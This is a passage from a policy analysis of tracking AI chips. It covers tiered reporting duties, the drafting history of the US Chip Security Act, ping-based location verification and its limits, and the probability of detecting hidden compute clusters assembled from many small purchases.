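The interval between checks depends on how fast a hidden cluster could finish its work. The example cluster of 1,000 H100e needs about 12 days for a run of 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit training. If its chips disappear just after a weekly check, the authority finds out seven days later. If the owner then has three days to explain, two days remain to inspect the site and, if the chips are gone, find them. Monthly checks with two weeks to explain would leave the chips missing for about six weeks, long enough for three such runs. Monthly checks would be enough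 for a government worried only about a training run the size of GPT-4's, which would take the cluster about 15 months. But no interval is short enough if the worry is that someone will run copies of a stolen model, since that work can begin on the first day.

Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as repairs, power cuts and badly configured firewalls. If the authority tracked 500,000 Tier 3 chips and 1 percent were silent in a given week, that would be 5,000 chips, five times as many as in the example cluster. At half an hour per chip, following them up would take more than 60 officials working full time. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the main American tracking bill would require 10 additional full-time staff and $12 million up to 2031. Those staff would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed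 exporters and prepare reports, so none would be available to follow up silent chips.

When a chip stops reporting its location, the owner should therefore have to explain first, and the authority should look at totals before single chips. It is routine for one of eight chips in a university laboratory to stop reporting, but if three hundred stop in the same week at companies with the same director, the authority has reason to send someone that day.

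### How a buyer moves up a tier

If tiers depended only on the strength of each chip, one company could collect any number of Tier 2 cards. The authority in the example therefore adds up the performance of all recorded chips held by an owner, its related companies and anyone who shares the site. If the total exceeds 16 H100e, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, the owner takes on Tier 3 duties for all of the chips. If it exceeds 500 H100e, half the example cluster, the chips must be kept at a registered and inspected site. A buyer of RTX 5090s would reach the first threshold at about 38 cards and the second at about 1,200.

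The first threshold would cover some teaching laboratories and gaming cafés. Their cards might be unable to prove their location, because reliable verification requires a key and software that the makers may not have provided. The authority could instead accept a signed monthly count of the cards and the right to visit the premises. Universities could tolerate this burden, though the owner of a gaming café might reasonably object to it.

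Tier 1 chips create a bigger gap because there are no sales records for the authority to add up. Someone could buy 4,400 RTX 5080s, enough for the example cluster, without appearing on any list. In the example, sellers must record any single order above 5 H100e, or about 22 of those cards, which closes part of the gap. An evader could still split the purchase into about 210 smaller orders, and the authority would need other evidence to connect them.

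Sale records also become less useful with age. Unlike a pill, which is used once, a graphics card lasts for years and may pass through several owners. After a few years, a Tier 2 record would often show only the card's first owner.

### What the Chip Security Act covers

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for some American chips, but only those that go abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. Its text has since changed a good deal, mostly in ways that make it less useful against hidden clusters.

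As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the covered products by export class, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Compute Law Blog explains that H100s and similar chips fall under 3A090 because their TPP is well above 4,800. The bill did not mention or exempt gaming cards. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 also have a TPP above 4,800, so the original wording probably covered both.

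Within two months, a July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let the commerce secretary narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. Huizenga's proposed addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), goes further. It excludes chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as well as any chip inside the United States. In the example, all of Tier 2 would be exempt, as would an H100 in Ohio.

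### Audits, certificates and pings

The original bill required exporters to fit covered chips with some means of location verification, but did not say which. The redraft of July 2025 listed the acceptable methods, and the June 2026 text keeps the list with small changes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps them under its control (the 2026 text also allows other companies that the secretary considers reliable)
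- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply
- any other method that the secretary finds convincing

These are alternatives, so a company might never have to install tracking software. The 2026 text also lets the secretary vary the method by region and by company, depending on the risk of diversion. A large American cloud company might only have to certify its inventory, while a little-known reseller in a smuggling hub would have to use pings. This system also has tiers, but it sorts chips by where they are and who holds them instead of by how powerful they are. That works well against smuggling, where the buyer matters a great deal, but much less well for an agreement between governments, because neither side would trust the other's national companies by default.

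Rehman objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice because owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand, and because nuclear inspectors already make unannounced visits. The objection is sound, and the wording gives the secretary enough discretion to address it.

Congress also narrowed what these methods have to establish. The 2025 bill required them to establish where a chip was, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026 requires only that they detect whether it has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which in practice mainly means China. A thousand H100s could be collected in one warehouse in a permitted country and still pass that test, as long as each was verified to be outside China.

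The drafters also removed the original bill's more ambitious ideas, which were to have the secretary study ways to verify what chips were computing and to alter the function of chips obtained illegally. They added that nothing in the Act directs the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. Plan A, by contrast, eventually depends on being able to halt chips remotely.

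### When somebody has to report

The change to the reporting rule is more useful. Under the 2025 bill, a licensed exporter had to report promptly after obtaining credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. An exporter who never checked would rarely obtain such information. The March 2026 version requires a report whenever a security mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. An exporter must therefore report a chip that stops responding and is not restored in that time, as in Tier 3 of the example.

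However, under the June text, the final rule only "may include" such a requirement. If the secretary leaves it out, nobody would have to tell the government when a chip stops responding.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism due | 180 days | one year | one year |
| What it has to establish | the chip's location | whether the chip was diverted | whether the chip was diverted |
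| Report to the government | on credible information of diversion or tampering | whenever a check fails | optional, whenever a check fails |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due | one year | two years | two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | compulsory within two more years | optional within two more years | optional within two more years |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | optional | optional | optional |

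The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If it were enacted in December 2026 with the June timetable, the Commerce Department would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by July 2027, publish proposed regulations by September, and require the first mechanisms by December. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman assumes that industry lobbying stretched the timetable. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance.

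The last row of the table matters most for finding clusters, because an authority needs a central record to add up what one owner holds. But the record has been optional from the start, and its purpose seems to have puzzled the people who worked on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, still contains the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a later treaty.

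### The bill in December 2026

The committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Either way, the bill faced little opposition. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

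The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law Congress has passed every year for half a century. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported in late November that the House had passed its defence bill without comparable chip-export provisions. The two chambers therefore had to add them while reconciling their versions.

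By early December 2026 they had apparently agreed to do so. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed for the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The three bills had undergone "minimal changes", but negotiators had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear whether the optional reporting duty from June had survived. The Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the package.

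### Tiers in force for exports to China

US rules on exports to China already treat chips differently by strength. Most weaker chips need no licence, the strongest face a presumption of refusal, and the January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review for some chips in between. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS expected approvals only for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the middle band requires chipmakers to identify their customers as a bank would, show that those customers identify their own, and vouch for the physical security of the places that house the chips. Together with the laboratory tests described earlier, this is almost as much paperwork as Tier 4 requires. But these are conditions for a sale, and they do not include a weekly location check.

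### Tiers by quantity

Other rules sort purchases by their size. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which put countries into three groups. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes them as close allies that faced few controls, a middle group that could import only a limited number of chips without specific licences, and countries that could import none. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer outside the last group could obtain the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s a year. One proposal would have cut that to 200. The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

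The allowance was small only in relative terms. A single buyer using all of it at a steady pace would have had the example cluster in about seven months. Because the allowance reset each year, a buyer could also have bought 1,700 H100e in December and another 1,700 in January. Under the lower figure, the same cluster would have taken one buyer five years, or five buyers one year. Both figures are far above MIRI's threshold of 16.

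The exception made more sense for the rule's actual purpose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt to stop chips from reaching China through third countries without blocking the growth of American and allied firms abroad. A rule with that aim can let a university order a few hundred chips, since so few make little difference to a country's total.

The Commerce Department's withdrawn draft of early 2026 also started from the size of the purchase. Its easiest tier, which Tom's Hardware puts at up to 1,000 GB300s or equivalent, would have allowed between 2,500 and 3,800 H100e in one delivery, depending on the precision, or at least two and a half example clusters. An order that looks small to an export official could therefore contain several times the chips needed for a dangerous project, which shows how much the two purposes differ.

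Quantity tiers catch a buyer with many weak chips, whom chip tiers miss if each chip falls just below the threshold. The quantity should be measured in units of performance, because a limit on the number of chips favors whoever buys the strongest ones. The weakness of quantity tiers is that they depend on knowing who the buyer is, whereas under chip tiers an H100 carries the same duties whoever owns it.

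Suppose an evader wants 1,000 H100e in RTX 5090s, which takes 2,400 cards. Under chip tiers alone, one buyer could collect them all, and the only trace would be sale records that nobody had a duty to add up. One buyer would also have been enough under the old exception for small orders. With the 16-H100e line added to the chip tiers, the evader needs at least 63 buyers who appear unrelated, and has to keep the cards at separate addresses or hope that no inspector visits the shared one. The line is much less effective against a government that wants to cheat than against a private group, because a government could quickly invent 63 companies.

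## Checking where a chip is

An owner who has to report a chip's address can report a false one, so the authority needs some way to check. It can send an inspector, accept the word of a company it trusts, rely on satellite positioning or time the chip's replies to messages. The last method, called ping-based location verification, has interested researchers most because it needs no visit and works on some chips already in data centres.

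### Timing a reply

The method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within a thousandth of a second, it must be fairly close, because no signal could have made a long journey in that time. The authority sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places, and each check takes five steps:

1. A landmark picks a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock as it sends the number to the chip.
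2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. It checks the signature against the maker's records to confirm which chip replied.
5. It converts the time into a maximum distance, and the authority compares the results from several landmarks.

The conversion is

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

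Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 km in a vacuum, or 100 km over fibre. The 100 km limit holds only if the signal went through fibre. Some financial traders send prices between cities by microwave because signals travel faster through air than through glass, and a determined evader could do the same. An authority that wants a guarantee should use 150 km.

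An owner can easily delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. It can't answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds. The owner could leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenge, but that computer can't sign without the chip's key, and forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen for signing takes as long. The chip also can't prepare its answers in advance, because the landmark picks a new number every time. The check depends on the key staying secret, because with a copy of it, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply within a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

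The check doesn't depend on the chip's own clock, since only the landmark measures time. Network congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the landmark can keep its effect small by sending fifty challenges and using the fastest reply.

With several landmarks, the authority knows that the chip lies in the area where all the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a version in which a chip pings a dozen or more landmarks to triangulate its position. An owner can shift the apparent position by adding a different delay to each reply if the authority treats each delay as the chip's actual distance. If the authority instead treats each delay only as a maximum, extra delay just makes the circles larger and leaves the owner with less proof of where the chip is.

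### A region, not a building

A circle with a radius of 150 km covers about 71,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. If two landmarks 200 km apart each receive a reply within a millisecond, their circles overlap by only about 15,500 square kilometres, but that is still ten times the area of Greater London.

Real replies are also slower than the ideal because cables bend, routers delay data, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance, so 5 milliseconds of signing time would add 750 km. The authority could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it were sure that nobody could make a chip sign faster. Cryptographers have a better solution called distance bounding, in which the chip answers the timed challenge with something it can compute very quickly from a secret agreed beforehand, then signs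 a record of the exchange after the timing ends.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, puts the precision of location checks at about 50 miles (80 km). That requires the signal to make a round trip within about 0.5 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 0.8 milliseconds over fibre, including the chip's own processing time. This might be possible for a chip in a data centre next to a landmark, but the figure seems optimistic in general.

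Enforcing export controls usually requires much less. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the nearest part of mainland China, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. The test is harder to pass near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about 0.9 milliseconds, and many chips that really are in Hanoi would be too slow.

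Delayed replies are a worse problem for finding clusters than coarse precision, because an owner can make chips in one warehouse look scattered by slowing their responses. Delay doesn't help a smuggler, who needs a distant chip to look near and can't make its reply travel faster than light. The authority could require owners to prove that their chips are apart by having each chip answer a landmark close to its declared address. But a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds, even with no processing time, only places a chip within 15 km of the landmark. Covering the contiguous United States with circles that small would take more than 11,000 landmarks, and two chips in the same town could still share a building.

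### Inspectors, certificates and satellites

Pinging is cheap because a few landmarks can check very many chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate by IAPS, the think tank behind the gaming-card study, that the world's main data centres would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Shared among the 500,000 Tier 3 chips in the previous section's example, that is $5 to $25 per chip a year. IAPS researchers also suggest that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. By contrast, the 11,000 landmarks needed to locate American chips to within 15 km would cost at least $275 million a year at the same price per server.

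Inspection costs depend on the number of sites. Suppose one visit costs $5,000 in staff time and travel. That is 50 cents per chip at a data centre with 10,000 chips, but $625 per chip at a university laboratory with eight. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls visits effective but labour-intensive, and recommends them for high-risk exports rather than for routine use. It also considers video tours directed by a remote auditor, which cost less but are easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage.

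An inspector can identify the exact building a chip is in, but only on the day of the visit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler moved 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Inspectors may also be looking at the wrong machines. In a March 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The intermediary in that case allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers, of which about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations.

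Pings would have helped in both cases. Once the Malaysian chips reached China, they could not have answered a landmark near their original site in time, and a replica without a real chip has no key to sign with. Inspectors can also use the keys without timing replies. If they cut a site's outside connections and ask every chip to sign a fresh number, each valid reply must come from inside the building.

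Owner certification costs very little if the company already keeps an inventory, and it is as precise as that inventory, which can be down to the rack. But the authority has to believe the owner, and a shell company set up for one shipment loses nothing if it is caught lying.

Satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres outdoors, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls. An operator could put an antenna on the roof, but the owner would control it, and Transformer notes that GPS is easy to spoof. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* says GPS suits laptops and phones but AI chips need pings. GeoComply has a commercial interest because it sells location checks, but the distinction is sound.

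| Method | Cost | Precision | What the authority has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | low per chip once the landmarks exist | country or region | the chip's key and the maker that certified it |
| Site inspection | high per visit, but low per chip at a large site | building, on the day of the visit | the inspectors |
| Video tour | lower than a visit | building, if the footage is genuine | the footage |
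| Owner certification | low | as good as the owner's inventory | the owner |
| Satellite positioning | low for phones, higher for data centres | a few metres outdoors | the receiver and the signal |

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes it as an investigation of how location checks can and cannot improve the enforcement of export controls. The news site Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest method the Chip Security Act would accept. MIT Technology Review also considers pings the hardest method to evade.

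Pings cost less than signed statements because a statement is useful only if somebody regularly counts the chips. This ranking applies to export controls, and pings would lose much of their advantage if the authority had to find a particular building.

### What already works

Researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, they used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that an authority could rent many of the servers it needs as landmarks. The chip's owner was cooperative, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would work against an owner trying to cheat.

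In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own optional software, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It was to arrive first on Blackwell chips, while Nvidia looked for ways to support older ones. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) says it is free for customers with data-centre chips from the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

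Most of the service is ordinary maintenance. A program on each server collects readings such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The service also includes attestation, in which a chip generally measures its own firmware as it starts up, then signs the measurements with its secret key. Nvidia describes a remote service that checks a chip's integrity against reference manifests, which record what the firmware should look like. If somebody has altered the firmware, the measurements won't match. This matters for pings because altered firmware might misuse the key.

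TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence monitors it without attestation, even though researchers have shown that it can sign a timed reply. An authority that relied on Fleet Intelligence would therefore have weaker evidence about the H100, the most familiar chip in Tier 3.

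Fleet Intelligence was voluntary for most customers. Early in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

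On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader requirement. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show American export auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 1 percent of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

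This is a company policy, and much of it is still vague. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method for checking locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply. The policy excludes chips inside the United States and all gaming cards.

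Even so, Nvidia's requirement that customers use a location tool weakens one of the industry's main objections, because the company evidently believes the tool works to some degree. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act on the grounds that its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could comply. Infobae reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed the story.

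Another objection has held up better. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) argued that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A ping can't show who is using the chip, so an authority needs customer records or a rule on remote access like the one BIS issued in November.

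Someone has to certify which keys belong to real chips, and Nvidia does this for its own chips. Under an agreement between governments, a maker that wanted to help its government cheat could certify extra keys and load them onto small computers at a declared site. Those computers would then answer pings for chips that were somewhere else. Each side would therefore want inspectors to open some of the racks and check that the replies came from real chips.

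### Which consumer chips could answer

Many consumer devices already contain the necessary kind of key. CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chips in iPhones and MacBooks, which ensures that a device runs only legitimate system software. Modern games consoles also have built-in keys, which their makers use to block pirated games and banned machines. Many PCs have a trusted platform module, a security component that some video games use to combat cheating.

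Gaming cards seem to be further behind than phones and consoles, although they are the consumer chips that matter most for a hidden cluster. Fleet Intelligence does not cover them, and Nvidia doesn't appear to advertise an equivalent attestation service. The PC's security module is little help because it identifies the computer, and the owner can move the graphics card to another one. A rule-maker who looked only at phones and consoles would greatly overestimate how ready consumer hardware is.

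If a card already contains a suitable key, adding attestation may require only new software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that developers can build some of these mechanisms on existing features, such as the check that a chip loads only approved firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors the company would have to track already contain the required key. IAPS estimates that deployment on those data-centre chips could take as little as six months.

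If a card has no protected key, software can't add one, because the owner could read any key stored in ordinary memory and copy it to another machine. The maker would have to build a small secure unit into its next design to hold the key and sign with it. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, so if a requirement were adopted at the end of 2026, cards with the unit might not go on sale until 2029. The millions of cards sold in the meantime would never have it.

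Makers wouldn't have to design the unit from scratch. Caliptra, an open design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, gives server chips a verifiable identity. In a press release, PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for Caliptra, describes a system that creates a different secret for each chip and stores data in memory that can be written only once. An independent laboratory assessed the company's product for resistance to physical attacks. A graphics card would need much the same parts as a server chip. The maker would also have to record every key at the factory and run a service for years to check the signatures.

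Under the illustrative tiers, location checks begin at about 38 RTX 5090s, so few owners of gaming cards would use the feature. The maker would still have to put a key in every card, since it can't know which ones will end up in large collections. Nvidia may have a commercial reason to do this. Some customers already buy gaming cards in bulk for AI training, in breach of its terms of service, and attestation could help the company reserve data-centre work for its more expensive chips.

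Even with a key, a card in a home would be difficult to locate. Cable broadband often adds about 10 milliseconds before a signal has left the neighbourhood, which adds 1,500 km to the maximum distance at which the card could be. A 1,500 km margin is too wide to prove that a card in Columbus, Ohio, is in the United States, because Canada is less than 300 km away. For gaming cards, the key would be more useful to an inspector who wants to know which individual cards are in a room.

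### Chips that don't reply

A chip can respond to a ping only if it has power and a connection. Chips in transit or storage have neither, so pings cannot locate them. A cluster can also train a model without any connection to the outside world, because its chips only have to exchange data with one another. The authority therefore cannot tell from pings whether unresponsive chips are in storage or in a working cluster that is offline.

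The secrecy of the keys is another weak point. CNAS warns that the security features in commercial chips are generally not designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, and would need considerable strengthening. If every chip has its own key, an evader has to extract a thousand keys to hide a thousand chips, unless a single flaw exposes many at once. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises a draft of the Chip Security Act for not specifying how anyone would verify a chip's location after an attacker had compromised its protected area.

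The bill would also let a chip that doesn't report its location keep working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. CNAS describes a related mechanism called offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its licence as it works, then slows down or stops when the licence runs out. An owner who stayed out of contact would eventually lose use of the chip. But whoever issued the licences could then stop everyone's chips, which is a much greater power than knowing roughly where they are.

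## Finding a cluster assembled from many small purchases

Location checks can find only registered chips. Weak cards on open sale are not registered, so an authority looking for a cluster of them has to detect either the purchases or the finished cluster. The single-unit limit makes the purchases easier to detect, because the evader risks exposure with each extra card.

Suppose each purchase has the same probability *p* of exposing the cluster, and no purchase affects the others. Exposure here means that an official follows up the purchase and gets as far as the cluster. The chance of escaping once is 1 − *p*, and the chance of escaping *n* times in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so

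chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, an evader who builds the example cluster of 1,000 H100e by buying 1,000 chips of 1 H100e each has about a 63 percent chance of exposure. If the limit is a third of an H100e, the evader needs 3,000 purchases and the chance rises to about 95 percent.

| Strongest chip on open sale | Purchases needed | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
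|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 H100e | 334 | 3% | 28% | 97% |
| 1 H100e | 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| one third of an H100e | 3,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the cards lose half their performance by working together, the number of purchases doubles, and the 63 percent becomes 86.

The value of *p* matters as much as the number of purchases. Cutting the limit to a third achieves almost nothing if *p* also falls to a third, which could easily happen because weaker cards are more common and attract less attention. Nobody appears to have measured *p* for graphics cards.

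### Bulk deals and corrupt distributors

The formula depends on the number of purchases, and an evader can reduce that number by buying many cards at once. Under the illustrative tiers, sellers record only single orders above 5 H100e, so someone could buy 4,400 RTX 5080s in about 210 orders just under that threshold. If each order has a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 19 percent. The authority would have to expose 1.4 percent of such orders to raise that chance back to 95 percent. A cryptocurrency miner closing down might sell 3,000 used cards in a single deal, which would lower the chance to 0.1 percent.

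A single gap in the monitoring can also hide all of an evader's purchases. Suppose half of all evaders have found a way of buying that the authority never notices, while the other half run a 0.2 percent risk of detection with each purchase. The average risk per purchase is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of catching an evader who makes 3,000 purchases falls from 95 percent to about 50 percent. Forcing the evader to make 30,000 purchases would not raise that chance.

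A single corrupt distributor could create this problem by selling 3,000 cards to one customer and recording them as sales to 3,000 invented households. If one evader in three can find such a distributor, the 95 percent falls to about 63 percent, which eliminates the entire benefit of the lower limit.

For cards with sale records, the authority can detect invented customers inexpensively by visiting a random sample of recorded buyers. Suppose the distributor sells 30,000 recorded cards a year, 3,000 of them to invented customers. If the authority picks 30 names at random and visits them, it has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one invented customer. The authority has to pick the names itself, because the distributor would otherwise supply 30 real ones. This check doesn't work for cards without sale records.

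Links between purchases sometimes help the authority find a cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. An evader who recruits 60 people to buy 50 cards each also risks that one of them will talk. If each has a 2 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 70 percent.

### Checking a register by sample

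An authority can use the same formula to work out how many registered chips to check. If 1.5 percent of the chips on a register are missing, a chip picked at random has a 98.5 percent chance of being in place. The chance that 200 randomly picked chips are all in place is 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5 percent. Checking 200 chips therefore finds at least one missing about 95 percent of the time, whether the register lists 50,000 chips or 5 million.

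A single cluster is harder to find by sampling. Suppose an evader has removed 1,000 of 500,000 registered H100s, or 0.2 percent. A random sample of 200 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, and the authority would need to check about 1,500 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Cheating is even harder to detect when some chips are missing for innocent reasons. If 1 percent of chips are always away for repair or wrongly recorded, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them even when nobody is cheating. If cheating removes another 1.5 percent, the expected number rises to five. An authority that acts only when it finds five or more missing chips will raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, but it will catch the cheating only about 56 percent of the time. It can do better by taking a larger sample or by ruling out the innocent explanations one by one.

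A stock count has already found a large gap at one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, or 37 percent fewer. If that share of a company's chips were missing, a check of ten chips chosen at random from its records would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The count did not show where Megaspeed's other 50,000 chips were or whether anyone had broken the law.

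### How much is 1.5 percent?

Plan A aims to locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, which would leave the same 1.5 percent used in these examples. Of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, 1.5 percent is about 300,000 chips. That number would be larger by the time of the deal. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, and 1.5 percent of that is 3 million H100e, enough for 3,000 clusters the size of the example.

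The planners also estimated how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal. Their supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total, acquired without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of 200 million H100e, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, though one of the planners notes that this does not account for later detection.

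It is hard to judge from public evidence whether governments could reach 98.5 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be 5 percent of the total, more than three times the 1.5 percent left over under Plan A.

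Governments could do better than outside researchers, because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. Most of the chips also seem to be in places that are hard to hide. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post about the plan, puts about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centres that a government could declare. So 98.5 percent is a plausible aim for two governments that cooperate, but nobody has come close yet. That target covers only AI chips, so a warehouse full of gaming cards would not count towards the missing 1.5 percent.

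### Power, heat, equipment and staff

If the authority misses the purchases, it can still look for the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping people from acquiring chips outside the agreement, finding hidden chips, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these tasks to fail as dangerous clusters get smaller, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

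| Size of site | Power | Cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 known data centres this large or larger |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | millions of medium-sized businesses |

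The clue to a cluster of 10,000 H100e is a cooling tower on an unusually small building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

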